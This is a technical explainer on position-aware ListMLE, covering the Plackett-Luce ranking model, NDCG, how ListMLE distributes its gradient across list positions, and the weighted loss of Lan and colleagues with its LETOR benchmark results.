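# Position-aware ListMLE: weighting the top of a ranking in Plackett-Luce training

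## Ranked lists, the Plackett-Luce model and NDCG

Position-aware ListMLE is a loss function for training models to rank items. It modifies an older loss, ListMLE, by giving more weight to the choices near the top of the list. Both belong to learning to rank, a branch of machine learning closely tied to search engines, which rank documents. Xia, Liu and colleagues introduced ListMLE in *Listwise Approach to Learning to Rank* (2008). The same kind of loss is now also used to train language models. The training data contains several responses to each prompt, ranked by a person or a scoring model, and training pushes the language model towards the better ones. Wu, Qian and colleagues note in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) that many modern preference datasets have this form.

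### Learning from ranked lists

A training example is a set of items and their correct order, called the target ranking. The model gives each item a numerical score separately, and sorting the items by score produces the predicted ranking. Xia and colleagues give efficiency as the reason for scoring items separately. Five items, for example, have 120 possible orders but need only five scores. Training adjusts the model on many such lists, in the hope that its scores will also sort new lists correctly.

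Pairwise methods split each list into pairs of items and train on comparisons between them. Cao, Qin and colleagues (2007), in *Learning to Rank*, objected that this ignores the fact that ranking is a prediction about a whole list, so they trained on whole lists instead. Annotators can also rank five responses faster than they can label all ten pairs among them, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026).

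Take five responses to the prompt "Why do we always see the same side of the Moon?" and call them A to E.

| Response | Content | Rating | Score | exp(score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Correct and clear: the Moon turns once per orbit, and explains why | 4 | 2.77 | 16 |
| B | Correct, but long-winded | 3 | 2.08 | 8 |
| C | Correct, but gives no cause | 2 | 1.39 | 4 |
| D | Vague | 1 | 0.69 | 2 |
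| E | Wrong: the Moon does not turn at all | 0 | 0.00 | 1 |

A human judge's ratings set the target ranking as A, B, C, D, E, and the model in training produces the scores. Both columns are invented for illustration, with the scores spaced so that exp(score) doubles with each step up the list.

Each rating occurs once here, so only one order fits the ratings. In search data, a query usually has far more documents than there are rating levels, so many documents share a rating and several orders fit. Jagerman, Kiseleva and de Rijke (2017), in *Modeling Label Ambiguity for Neural List-Wise Learning to Rank*, point out that ListMLE then has to pick one of these orders and treat it as correct, so the model learns preferences between equally rated documents that are not in the ratings.

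### The Plackett-Luce model

Training on whole rankings requires a probability for each one. A general distribution over the 120 orders of five responses would need 119 free parameters. Plackett (1975), in *The Analysis of Permutations*, studied distributions with up to that many parameters and applied them to data that included election votes. The Plackett-Luce model, named after Plackett and the psychologist R. Duncan Luce, needs only one score per item.

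It builds a ranking from the top down. At stage 1 it chooses an item for position 1 from the whole list, with probability proportional to exp(score). That item leaves the pool. At stage 2 the model chooses the next item in the same way from those left, and so on until the pool is empty. Write $s_{(i)}$ for the score of the item that the target ranking puts in position $i$. The probability of the target ranking of $n$ items is then the product of the stage probabilities:

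$$P(\text{target ranking}) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\exp(s_{(i)})}{\sum_{j=i}^{n} \exp(s_{(j)})}$$

The sum in the denominator starts at $j=i$ because the items in earlier positions have already gone. For the five responses:

- Stage 1 chooses A from all five, with probability 16/31 = 0.516.
- Stage 2 chooses B from B, C, D and E, with probability 8/15 = 0.533.
- Stage 3 chooses C from C, D and E, with probability 4/7 = 0.571.
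- Stage 4 chooses D from D and E, with probability 2/3 = 0.667.
- Stage 5 has only E left, so its probability is 1.

The product is 0.105. The model's scores already sort the list correctly, so no other order of the five has a higher probability. The reverse order, E to A, is 1,024 times less likely. Only one response remains at the last stage, so Wu and colleagues count $K-1$ choices in a list of $K$ responses.

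Xia, Zhai and Wang (2019), in *Plackett-Luce Model for Learning-to-Rank Task*, explain the same procedure with a horse race. The winner comes from the full field and the runner-up from the remaining horses. If only the first three places matter, one can stop after the third horse, which is called truncation. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives the untruncated version as a way to train reward models, which score a language model's responses.

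Adding the same constant to every score leaves the Plackett-Luce probabilities unchanged, because it multiplies the numerator and denominator of every fraction by the same factor. The probabilities therefore depend only on the differences between scores.

The other property is that the probability of ranking one item above another doesn't depend on the rest of the list. The model puts A above B with probability 16/(16+8), or two thirds, whether or not C, D and E are included. Hunter (2004), in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models*, calls this internal consistency and derives it from Luce's choice axiom of 1959, to which the model is equivalent. The property lets lists with different members share one scale. Hunter estimated the strengths of 83 drivers from 36 car races in the 2002 NASCAR season, although many of the drivers entered only some of the races. The property is also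 a substantive assumption about judges, whose preference between A and B might well change once they have seen C.

### From probability to loss: ListMLE

ListMLE is the negative logarithm of this probability. The logarithm turns the product over stages into a sum:

$$L = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big[ \log \sum_{j=i}^{n} \exp(s_{(j)}) - s_{(i)} \Big]$$

Each bracket is one stage's term. It is small when the correct item's score is well above the scores of the other items still in the pool. In the example, the five terms are 0.66, 0.63, 0.56, 0.41 and 0, which sum to a loss of 2.26. Lowering the loss raises the probability of the target ranking, which is why the name includes MLE, short for maximum likelihood estimation.

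The loss stays above zero even though the model sorts the five responses correctly. It falls further if the gaps between the correctly ordered scores grow, so training continues to widen them.

Xia and colleagues chose this loss partly because it is continuous, differentiable and convex, and can be computed in time proportional to the length of the list. ListNet, the earlier listwise method of Cao and colleagues, compares two probability distributions over rankings. The full comparison requires a sum over all $n!$ orders, so in practice people use a faster approximation that uses only the top of the list.

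With two items ListMLE becomes something much older. There is one real choice, and its probability is

$$\frac{\exp(s_{(1)})}{\exp(s_{(1)})+\exp(s_{(2)})} = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-(s_{(1)}-s_{(2)}))}$$

For two items, the Plackett-Luce model is the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons, which Hunter traces to 1929. The loss reduces to $\log(1+\exp(-(s_{(1)}-s_{(2)})))$, which depends only on the gap between the two scores. For A and B alone it is 0.41. The loss grows almost in proportion to the size of the gap when the gap is negative, and approaches zero as the gap becomes large and positive. This pairwise loss is common in language-model training. With log-probability ratios as scores, it is the loss of direct preference optimisation (DPO), as *Preference Models assume Proportional Hazards of Utilities* (2025) observes.

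A two-item list has only one stage where an error is possible, so weighting that stage by position only rescales the loss for that list. The division of weight between the top and bottom of a list matters only when there are at least three items.

The original justification for ListMLE did not include position weights. Xia and colleagues wanted a smooth substitute for what they called the 0–1 loss, which is zero if the predicted ranking matches the target ranking exactly and one otherwise. Swapping the two worst responses therefore incurs the same loss as swapping the two best or reversing the whole list. They noted that in real applications the loss can depend on the positions of the misplaced items, and they left that case for future work.

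### NDCG

Search researchers already had a measure that accounts for position. *Cumulated Gain-Based Evaluation of IR Techniques* (Järvelin and Kekäläinen, 2002) gives each document a gain based on its relevance, since a highly relevant document is worth more to a reader than a marginally relevant one. It then discounts the gain of documents further down the list, because the reader is less likely to get to them.

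In the version that Burges (2010), in *From RankNet to LambdaRank to LambdaMART*, gives for web search, an item rated $r$ has gain $2^r-1$, with ratings from 0 to 4. The discount at position $i$ is $1/\log_2(1+i)$. Multiplying each item's gain by the discount of the position where the model placed it, and adding up, gives the discounted cumulative gain (DCG). Dividing by the largest DCG that any order of the same items could reach gives the normalised measure, NDCG:

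$$\text{NDCG} = \frac{1}{\text{DCG}_{\max}} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{2^{r_i}-1}{\log_2(1+i)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the rating of the item in position $i$ of the predicted ranking. A perfect order scores 1. In NDCG@k, the sums stop at position $k$. With the five responses in their target order, the calculation is as follows.

| Position | Discount | Response | Gain | Gain × discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
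| 1 | 1 | A | 15 | 15.00 |
| 2 | 0.631 | B | 7 | 4.42 |
| 3 | 0.5 | C | 3 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 0.431 | D | 1 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 0.387 | E | 0 | 0.00 |

The total, 21.35, is the best attainable DCG. A alone contributes 70% of it.

One can loosely read the discount as the share of readers who reach a given position, with everyone seeing the first result and fewer than four in ten reaching the fifth. The decline is steep at first and then slow. Järvelin and Kekäläinen rejected dividing by the position as too severe, since it would not allow for persistent readers. In their scheme, with a base-2 logarithm, a document at position 1,024 keeps a tenth of its value. They meant the base to be adjustable, with a larger base representing a more patient reader.

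Their original formula divided by the logarithm of the position, without the added 1, and applied no discount at position 1. With base 2, the first and second positions therefore counted equally. In the later formula, the weight drops most between the first and second positions, so how much NDCG favors the top of the list depends partly on the version used.

The gains add to the effect. If the model swaps A and B and leaves the rest in order, the discounts at positions 1 and 2 differ by 0.369 and the gains by 8, so DCG falls by about 2.95 and NDCG drops to 0.862. If the model swaps D and E instead, the discounts differ by 0.044 and the gains by 1, and NDCG drops only to 0.998. The mistake at the top lowers NDCG about 67 times as much, with a factor of roughly eight from the discounts and another eight from the gains.

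### Why training needs a substitute

Gradient descent, the standard training method, can't train on NDCG directly. It needs to know how the objective responds to a small change in each score, and a small change almost never affects NDCG. If B's score rises from 2.08 to 2.5, the sorted order stays the same, so NDCG stays at 1. When B's score passes A's at 2.77, NDCG drops abruptly to 0.862. *Learning to Rank with Nonsmooth Cost Functions* (Burges, Ragno and Le, 2006) explains that measures of this kind depend on the scores only through the sorted order, so their derivatives are either zero or undefined.

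Training therefore uses a smooth substitute, such as ListMLE. Burges and colleagues distinguished the target cost, which people want to reduce, from the optimisation cost, which training reduces. They thought a large mismatch between the two would very likely harm accuracy. *An Alternative Cross Entropy Loss for Learning-to-Rank* (2019) describes most existing ranking losses as only loosely related to measures such as NDCG.

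The ListMLE loss can be only loosely related to NDCG, as the five responses illustrate. Swapping the scores of A and B raises the loss from 2.26 to 2.68, and swapping those of D and E instead raises it to 2.95. Both swaps involve the same difference in score, but the loss is higher for the D and E swap, which barely lowers NDCG.

ListMLE can still do well on NDCG. When Xia and colleagues tested it on OHSUMED, a benchmark of 106 search queries, it beat two other listwise methods, ListNet and RankCosine. At NDCG@1, which scores only the first position, it led the runner-up by more than five points. A model that orders whole lists correctly also gets the top positions right, so the choice of which mistakes to avoid matters only when the model can't avoid them all.

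NDCG gives the most weight to the first few positions, which users care about most, but Lan, Zhu and colleagues (2014) argue in *Position-Aware ListMLE* that ListMLE treats all positions as equally important. The top-heaviness gap is the difference between how strongly NDCG and the training loss favour the top of the list.

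## How plain ListMLE spreads its gradient over a list

Whether ListMLE treats all positions as equally important depends on whether one counts by stage or by item. The loss is a sum over stages, but training changes the scores of items, and one item can take part in many stages.

### The push on each item

Gradient descent changes each score in proportion to the derivative of the loss with respect to that score, and in the opposite direction. The item that belongs in position $k$ stays in the pool from stage 1 to stage $k$. Its score enters the denominator at each of those stages, and differentiating the logarithm of the denominator gives the item's choice probability at that stage. At stage $k$ its score also enters the numerator, which contributes $-1$. The derivative is therefore

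$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_{(k)}} = -1 + \sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i(k), \qquad p_i(k) = \frac{\exp(s_{(k)})}{\sum_{j=i}^{n} \exp(s_{(j)})}$$

Here $p_i(k)$ is the probability that stage $i$ would choose this item. Training raises the score when the derivative is negative and lowers it when the derivative is positive.

The sum of an item's win probabilities is the number of times it would win on average if each of its stages were rerun once with the pool that the target ranking leaves for that stage. In the target ranking the item wins exactly once, so training lowers its score if the sum is above 1 and raises it if the sum is below 1. Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) derive the same formula for language-model responses in *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings*. They warn against reading the sum as a probability, because it adds probabilities from different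 stages.

A single pass down the list and back gives every derivative, because factoring $\exp(s_{(k)})$ out of the sum leaves a running total of one over each pool's sum. The same running total appears in survival analysis. *Preference Models assume Proportional Hazards of Utilities* shows that the Plackett-Luce likelihood matches the partial likelihood of the Cox model, a standard model of the time until an event. An estimator from 1972 uses the running total to recover the part of the Cox model that the partial likelihood leaves out.

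If the model gives the five responses about the Moon equal scores, each choice probability is one divided by the number of items left, and the derivatives are as follows.

| Stage | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.80 | +0.20 | +0.20 | +0.20 | +0.20 |
| 2 | | −0.75 | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| 3 | | | −0.67 | +0.33 | +0.33 |
| 4 | | | | −0.50 | +0.50 |
| 5 | | | | | 0 |
| Sum | −0.80 | −0.55 | −0.22 | +0.28 | +1.28 |

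Equal scores arise in practice when the scores are log-probability ratios between a language model and a fixed reference model. The two models are usually identical at the start of training, so every score starts at zero.

E, the worst response, gets the strongest push because it is a losing candidate in four stages, while A takes part in only one stage and wins it. D's score also falls, because its losses in the first three stages outweigh the upward push from stage 4. The pushes sum to zero across the list. Yamashita and colleagues prove this for any scores, and it also follows from the fact that adding a constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged.

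The imbalance grows with the length of the list. When all scores are equal, the push on the best of $n$ items is $1-1/n$, which stays below 1. The push on the worst is $1/2 + 1/3 + \dots + 1/n$, which grows like the logarithm of $n$, from 1.93 for 10 items to 4.19 for 100 and 6.49 for 1,000. In a long list with equal scores, training raises the scores of roughly the top 63% of items and lowers the rest.

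With unequal scores the imbalance can be much larger. Holý and Zouhar (2021), in *Modelling time-varying rankings with autoregressive and score-driven dynamics*, work out the limits while building a model of sports results. The upward push on any item is always below 1. The downward push on the item in position $k$ can come arbitrarily close to $k-1$, so the last item in a list of 100 can receive a downward push of almost 99. In their example, three teams have scores 2, 0 and −2. If the teams finish in that order, no push exceeds 0.14. If they finish in reverse, the favourite receives a downward push of 1.75, while the surprise winner receives an upward push of only 0.98.

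Part of the push on E comes from stage 1, where lowering E helps A to win, so a large push on the worst item does not by itself mean that training neglects the top. The ranking depends only on differences between scores, so the rate at which those differences grow is more informative. If each score can move freely, the gap between A and B grows at a rate of 0.25 (0.80 minus 0.55), while the gap between D and E grows at a rate of 1.00, four times as fast. In a list of 100, the bottom gap grows 99 times as fast as the top one, whereas NDCG gives more weight to the top.

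### Three meanings of equal weight

Reading the same table by stage, one per row, gives a different impression. The size of a stage's gradient is the sum of the absolute values in its row. The next table lists each stage's gradient size, its coefficient in the loss, and its contribution to the loss, again at equal scores.

| Stage | Coefficient | Gradient size | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.60 | 1.61 |
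| 2 | 1 | 1.50 | 1.39 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.33 | 1.10 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Plain ListMLE gives every stage the same coefficient, but the gradient and loss differ between stages. When the model guesses at random among $m$ remaining items, the gradient size is $2(1-1/m)$ and the loss is $\log m$. Both grow with $m$ because a random guess is more often wrong when there are more candidates. In a five-item list, stage 1 has 1.6 times the gradient of stage 4 and 2.3 times its loss. By these two measures, plain ListMLE already slightly favours the top of the list.

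The lean nearly disappears in long lists. With 100 items, the gradient size is 1.98 at stage 1 and still 1.96 at stage 50. The first ten stages supply 10.4% of the total, barely more than the 10% an even split would give. By contrast, NDCG's discount at position 50 is 0.18 of its value at position 1. The lean is still noticeable in language-model lists, which are usually much shorter than search results. Yamashita and colleagues, for example, sample eight responses per prompt in their coding experiments. In a full ranking of eight, the gradient size would fall from 1.75 at stage 1 to 1.00 at stage 7.

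The criticism that ListMLE gives every position the same importance is thus exactly right about coefficients and close to right about gradient sizes in search. But gradient sizes are mildly uneven in short lists, and the score gaps at the bottom widen quickly because the gradients from all the stages add up. Every stage in which E can lose pushes its score down, whereas the pushes on the items in between partly cancel.

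### The gradient moves to unsolved stages

The equal-score case applies only at the start of training. In general, the gradient size of stage $i$ is $2(1-p_i)$, where $p_i$ is the probability of the correct choice at that stage. As the model learns a choice, $p_i$ approaches 1 and the stage's gradient shrinks toward 0. Yamashita and colleagues describe this for a group of one correct response and two incorrect ones. The gradient on the correct response starts at 2/3 in size and shrinks as the model becomes more likely to rank that response first.

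With the scores from the previous section, where exp(score) is 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, the four stages that involve a choice have gradient sizes of 0.97, 0.93, 0.86 and 0.67. All are well below their starting values, but each stage's share of the total has barely changed because the model has learned each choice about equally well. The derivatives for A to E are now −0.48, −0.21, −0.03, +0.15 and +0.58.

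The split changes a lot when learning is uneven. Suppose the model has learned to put A first but still scores the other four equally, with exp(score) at 96 for A and 1 for each of the rest. Stage 1's gradient size is then 0.08, and its share of the total drops from 29% to 2%. The other 98% goes to sorting B, C, D and E. Suppose instead that the model can't separate A from B but has sorted everything below them, with exp(score) at 1,000, 1,000, 100, 10 and 1. Stage 1 then has about 64% of the gradient. The coefficients are the same in every case, but the gradient goes mostly to the choices the model still gets wrong or makes with little confidence.

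This makes equal coefficients less harmful than they sound, because a model that is bad at the top of the list gets most of its gradient there. The harm comes from stages that the model can't solve. If D and E are equally good and the training data orders such pairs at random, the correct choice at stage 4 has a probability of about one half however long training lasts. The stage keeps a gradient size of 1, raising D's score relative to E's on some lists and lowering it on others. These pushes cancel on average but add noise to every update. A search query with hundreds of irrelevant documents has hundreds of stages like this.

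All these figures concern the scores. A model computes its scores from shared parameters, so raising one response's score also shifts others. Even a response with a zero derivative can become more or less probable, as Yamashita and colleagues note.

### Two scorers that ListMLE and NDCG rank differently

Lan and colleagues show what equal coefficients can do with an example of five documents, rated from 5 for the best down to 1 for the worst. Listed from the best document to the worst, exp(score) is 4, 5, 3, 2, 1 for scorer 1 and 5, 4, 1, 2, 3 for scorer 2. Scorer 1 therefore swaps the top two documents, and scorer 2 reverses the bottom three. Under the Plackett-Luce model, the target ranking has these probabilities:

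- Scorer 1: 4/15 × 5/11 × 3/6 × 2/3 = 0.0404
- Scorer 2: 5/15 × 4/10 × 1/6 × 2/5 = 0.0089

The next table gives the resulting losses and NDCG values, including those for a scorer that assigns the same five numbers in the correct order.

| Scorer | ListMLE loss | NDCG |
|---|---|---|
| Correct order | 3.11 | 1.000 |
| Scorer 1 (top two swapped) | 3.21 | 0.871 |
| Scorer 2 (bottom three reversed) | 4.72 | 0.985 |

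Scorer 1 has the lower loss, but scorer 2 has the higher NDCG. In their worked example, Lan and colleagues print the discount as $\log\frac{1}{1+i}$, which is negative at every position. The values here use the correct form, $1/\log_2(1+i)$, which they give later in the paper. This puts the two scorers in the same order they report.

Compared with the correct order, the reversal at the bottom raises the loss 17 times as much as the swap at the top does (1.61 against 0.10). But the swap lowers NDCG almost nine times as much as the reversal does.

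The comparison isn't quite fair, though. Scorer 1 gets one pair of documents wrong, by a narrow margin in exp(score) of 5 against 4, while scorer 2 gets three pairs wrong, the worst by 3 against 1. ListMLE takes these margins into account, but NDCG depends only on the order. Even so, scorer 1's loss would exceed scorer 2's only if exp(score) for the second-best document rose from 5 to about 134, with the other scores unchanged.

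There is also a general reason for the result, which applies even when the margins are equal. Take two neighbouring items whose exp(score) values are $a$ and $b$, with $a$ the larger, and let $R$ be the sum of exp(score) over all the items below them. Swapping neighbours changes only one factor of the probability, as Chatterjee, Diaconis and Kim (2023), in *Enumerative Theory for the Tsetlin Library*, use in a proof about which rankings are more probable. If the model has the two items in the right order, swapping their scores raises the loss by

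$$\log\frac{a+R}{b+R}$$

For the last two items $R$ is zero, so the increase equals the whole gap between their scores. Higher up, $R$ is larger and the increase is smaller. This is why swapping D and E raised the loss more than swapping A and B did. Xia and colleagues remarked that the increase in loss after a swap depends on the positions of the items. For neighbours with a given score gap, this dependence is the opposite of NDCG's, since a swap raises the loss more the further down the list it is.

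The example compares two finished scorers, but further training can correct either one. At scorer 1's scores, the derivative is −0.73 for the best document and −0.21 for the second-best, so training raises the best document's score faster and would soon undo the swap. The losses in the table show which mistake ListMLE penalizes more, but this affects the final ranking only if the model can't correct both.

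### Does the chain rule make positions equal?

Lan and colleagues were puzzled that the Plackett-Luce probability, which is built from the top of the list down, ignores the importance of the top. They explain this by the chain rule, which allows a joint probability to be written as a product of conditional probabilities in any order. The product is the same if one starts with the item in position 5, then takes position 3 given position 5, and so on. They conclude that the Plackett-Luce probability treats all positions as equally important.

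Writing the formula from the top down does not by itself give the top any priority. But the chain rule can't explain why the stage terms in Plackett-Luce have equal coefficients, because it holds for every probability distribution over rankings, including very top-heavy ones. For example, a model could choose the item for position 1 in the usual way and then shuffle the other four at random. The negative log-probability of the target ranking would be stage 1's term plus the constant log 24, so training would improve position 1 and ignore the other positions.

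The different orders of decomposition aren't interchangeable in practice either. Only the top-down order gives softmax factors, each of them exp(score) divided by a sum over the pool. For just C, D and E, with exp(score) at 4, 2 and 1, the top-down probability of the correct order is 4/7 × 2/3, or 0.381. The bottom-up calculation starts with the probability that E comes last. This is the sum of the probabilities of C-D-E and D-C-E, 0.381 + 0.229, or 0.610. The probability that D is second, given that E is last, is then 0.625. The product is again 0.381, as the chain rule requires, but neither bottom-up factor has the softmax form. The loss also splits differently, into terms of 0.56 and 0.41 from the top down, and 0.50 and 0.47 from the bottom up.

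With more items, the other factors quickly become unwieldy. Chatterjee and colleagues give the probability that an item comes second as a sum over all the items that might have come first, and they need an integral for the last places. *Mult-DPO* (2026) derives a formula for the probability that $k$ chosen items all come ahead of the rest. If only one item is left over, this is the probability that it comes last. The formula has $2^k$ terms, compared with $k!$ for adding up the orders one by one, but the factor for the last of 21 responses still has about a million terms.

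A model that builds the ranking from the bottom up, using softmax to choose the worst item first, then the next worst, would be different from Plackett-Luce. Yellott (1980), in *Generalized Thurstone Models for Ranking*, goes through the proof for three items. If people choose by softmax both from best to worst and from worst to best, and each order has the same probability in both directions, then all the items must be equally strong. With C, D and E, a worst-first model that agrees with Plackett-Luce on every pair also gives C-D-E the same probability, because the scores are evenly spaced. But it gives D-C-E a probability of 0.190, where Plackett-Luce gives 0.229. In a computer search, Yellott found no difference above 0.05 for three items, and he thought differences this small were practically impossible to detect in an experiment.

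Mollica and Tardella (2018), in *Bayesian analysis of ranking data with the constrained Extended Plackett-Luce model*, estimate the order in which people fill the positions of a ranking from the data. Their model allows for people who choose their favourite and least favourite before ordering the middle. The order can be estimated only because softmax choices made in different orders can give the same ranking different probabilities.

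The equal coefficients come from maximum likelihood itself. Ragain and Ugander (2018), in *Choosing to Rank*, describe a Plackett-Luce ranking of $n$ items as $n-1$ independent choices and show that the likelihood of the ranking equals the likelihood of those choices. Each choice is one observation, so its log-probability enters the sum once. This is reasonable for estimating how strong each item is. In a car race, the order of the 30th and 31st finishers is evidence about those two drivers, and a statistician has no reason to give it less weight than the evidence about the winner. For a search engine, the order that far down matters less, because few readers ever see the 30th result.

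On this account, the remedy is to change the coefficients, and Lan and colleagues do so by giving larger weights to earlier stages. The order of decomposition then affects the loss. With equal coefficients, the loss for C, D and E is 0.97 in either order. Doubling only the term for the top position raises the loss to 1.52 in the top-down order but leaves it unchanged in the bottom-up order, where the top position comes last and its term is zero because only C remains.

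## Position-aware ListMLE: the weighted loss and its first tests

Lan and colleagues started from a strict order of priorities, in which position 1 comes before everything else, then position 2, and so on. They use the weighted loss, which is a weighted sum, as a practical substitute for this order.

### From a strict sequence to one loss

In the strict version, step 1 of learning finds the scoring functions that give the correct stage 1 choice the highest probability. Of these, step 2 keeps the ones that do best at stage 2, given the correct item in position 1. Each later step narrows the remaining functions in the same way, and Lan and colleagues pick at random among those left at the end. A later stage therefore matters only for choosing between functions that tie on all earlier stages, just as the second letter of a word matters in alphabetical order only when the first letters are the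 same.

If scorers 1 and 2 from the previous section were the only candidates, step 1 would select scorer 2, because it gives the best document a probability of 5/15 of coming first, while scorer 1 gives it 4/15. Scorer 1's better ordering of the bottom three documents would not affect the choice. Scorer 2 also has the higher NDCG.

With a richer set of functions, the strict sequence, taken literally, never trains position 2. If exp(score) can be anything from 1 to 16 for the five responses about the Moon, A's probability at stage 1 is highest when A has 16 and the other four have 1 each, which makes it 16/20, or 0.80. No other choice of scores does as well, so step 2 has only one function left to consider, and B, C, D and E stay tied. The scores 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 sort the whole list correctly, but they are eliminated at step 1 because they give A a probability of only 0.516. Without a limit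 on the scores, no function passes step 1, because a wider gap always raises the probability.

Lan and colleagues replace the sequence with a single objective by linear scalarisation, a standard method that adds up several objectives with a weight on each. They multiply the negative log-probability of each stage by a position weight $\alpha(i)$ and minimise the sum:

$$L_p = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha(i) \Big[ \log \sum_{j=i}^{n} \exp(s_{(j)}) - s_{(i)} \Big], \qquad \alpha(1) > \alpha(2) > \dots > \alpha(n)$$

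This is position-aware ListMLE, or p-ListMLE. The brackets are the same as in plain ListMLE, which is the case where every weight is 1.

The sum no longer gives earlier stages strict priority. If $\alpha(1)$ is 15 and $\alpha(4)$ is 1, losing 0.1 of log-probability at stage 1 raises the loss as much as losing 1.5 at stage 4. A model can therefore lower its loss by getting slightly worse at the top if it improves enough further down. For any finite set of scorers, making each weight a large enough multiple of the next restores the strict order. But no fixed multiple is large enough for every set, because two scorers can differ arbitrarily little at stage 1. These trade-offs also make the loss usable, because they let B, C, D and E have different scores.

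With decreasing weights, $L_p$ can be read as the negative log-likelihood of a set of truncated rankings, instead of one complete ranking. Suppose 15 people judge the Moon responses and all agree on the order, but most stop early: eight name only the best response, four name the top two in order, two name the top three and one names the top four. Stage 1 then occurs in all 15 answers, stage 2 in seven, stage 3 in three and stage 4 in one, so the ordinary Plackett-Luce loss on these answers has weights 15, 7, 3 and 1. The same works for any decreasing weights, with fractions of people where necessary. p-ListMLE is therefore equivalent to plain ListMLE on a mixture of truncated rankings, with the weights determining how many stop at each position.

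### The weighted gradient

Each stage's pushes on the scores scale with its weight. The derivative for the item that belongs in position $k$ becomes

$$\frac{\partial L_p}{\partial s_{(k)}} = -\alpha(k) + \sum_{i=1}^{k} \alpha(i)\, p_i(k)$$

where $p_i(k)$ is again the probability that stage $i$ would choose this item. The pushes still sum to zero across the list, because they cancel within each stage.

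In their experiments, Lan and colleagues set $\alpha(i) = 2^{n-i} - 1$. For five items the weights are 15, 7, 3, 1 and 0. The zero has no effect, since the last stage has only one item to choose from. The next table gives the derivatives for the Moon responses when all scores are equal. Its last row uses the weights divided by 6.5, so that the first four average 1, as in plain ListMLE.

| Loss | A | B | C | D | E |
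|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ListMLE | −0.80 | −0.55 | −0.22 | +0.28 | +1.28 |
| p-ListMLE | −12.00 | −2.25 | +2.75 | +5.25 | +6.25 |
| p-ListMLE, rescaled | −1.85 | −0.35 | +0.42 | +0.81 | +0.96 |

With the weights, A's score changes fastest instead of E's, and C's score falls instead of rising. The effect on the gaps between neighbours is even larger. From the top pair to the bottom pair, the gaps grow at rates of 0.25, 0.33, 0.50 and 1.00 under plain ListMLE, and at 9.75, 5.00, 2.50 and 1.00 under p-ListMLE before rescaling. The top gap therefore grows almost ten times as fast as the bottom one with the weights, compared with a quarter as fast without them.

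At equal scores, the gap between the items in positions $k$ and $k+1$ grows at the rate

$$\alpha(k) - \alpha(k+1) + \frac{\alpha(k+1)}{n-k}$$

With equal weights, only the fraction remains, and it is largest at the bottom of the list. Near the top of a long list, the fraction is tiny, so how much the gap grows depends almost entirely on the drop from one weight to the next. A schedule that starts high but stays nearly flat over the first few positions does little to separate the items there.

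The weights also limit extreme pushes. In a list of 100, the downward push on the last item cannot exceed the sum of the first 99 weights, which is about twice the top weight with the experimental weights and 99 times the top weight under plain ListMLE.

Position weights set priorities among the remaining errors, but the gradient still comes mostly from choices the model has not learned yet. Stage $i$ has a gradient of size $2\alpha(i)(1-p_i)$, so a large weight has little effect once $p_i$ is close to 1. In the earlier example, the model has learned to put A first, with exp(score) at 96 for A and 1 for each of the others. The weights raise stage 1's share of the gradient only from 2% to 7%, and stage 2 gets 63%.

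### The two scorers again

Lan and colleagues return to their example of two scorers and give a condition on the weights under which scorer 2 has the lower p-ListMLE loss, consistent with its higher NDCG. They do not apply their experimental weights to the example. Those weights give the following losses, with totals calculated from unrounded values.

| Stage | Weight | Scorer 1, plain | Scorer 2, plain | Scorer 1, weighted | Scorer 2, weighted |
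|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 1.32 | 1.10 | 19.83 | 16.48 |
| 2 | 7 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 5.52 | 6.41 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.69 | 1.79 | 2.08 | 5.38 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.41 | 0.92 | 0.41 | 0.92 |
| Total | | 3.21 | 4.72 | 27.83 | 29.18 |

Scorer 1, which swaps the top two documents, still has the lower loss. The weights Lan and colleagues tested therefore do not remove the contradiction they were meant to fix.

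Their condition for removing it is

$$\frac{\alpha(1)-\alpha(2)-\alpha(4)}{\alpha(1)-\alpha(2)+\alpha(3)-\alpha(4)} > \frac{\ln 4}{\ln 5} \approx 0.861$$

The experimental weights give 7/10, or 0.70. Missing the threshold would not by itself prove that the weights fail, because the derivation rounds some terms conservatively and some weights that miss it still work. The two losses do show that the experimental weights fail. Lan and colleagues say the condition is easy to meet if $\alpha(1)$ is far larger than the other weights. With the others at 7, 3 and 1, $\alpha(1)$ would have to exceed about 26.6 to meet it, although scorer 2 already has the lower loss once $\alpha(1)$ exceeds about 21.

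For geometric weights, where each is a fixed fraction of the one before, scorer 2 wins only if that fraction is below about 0.37. The weights used in the experiments roughly halve at each position in a long list, which is too slow for scorer 2 to win in this example.

Under plain ListMLE, reversing the bottom three documents raises the loss 17 times as much as swapping the top two. The weights cut this ratio to 1.6 (an increase of 3.81 against 2.45). The size of scorer 1's error also matters much more than before. Scorer 2 would now have the lower loss if exp(score) for scorer 1's second-best document rose from 5 to about 8.5. Under plain ListMLE, it would have to rise to 134.

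### The LETOR tests

The first tests used two datasets from LETOR 4.0, a collection of benchmarks for learning to rank. MQ2007-list has about 1,700 queries with an average of 700 documents each, and MQ2008-list has about 800 queries with an average of 1,000. Both provide a complete order of each query's documents, so there are no ties. Lan and colleagues trained ListMLE and p-ListMLE by stochastic gradient descent, which updates the model using a small part of the data at a time. They chose the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, from a short list of values and ran at most 500 iterations.

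The formula for the weights comes from NDCG's gain, not its discount. Giving the document in position $i$ a rating of $n-i$ makes its gain $2^{n-i}-1$. The choice rests on a consistency theorem that links p-ListMLE to a variant of NDCG.

They report the following improvements in NDCG@10 for p-ListMLE over the three older methods.

| Compared with | MQ2007-list | MQ2008-list |
|---|---|---|
| ListMLE | 0.95% | 0.54% |
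| ListNet | 0.85% | 0.22% |
| RankCosine | 1.48% | 0.32% |

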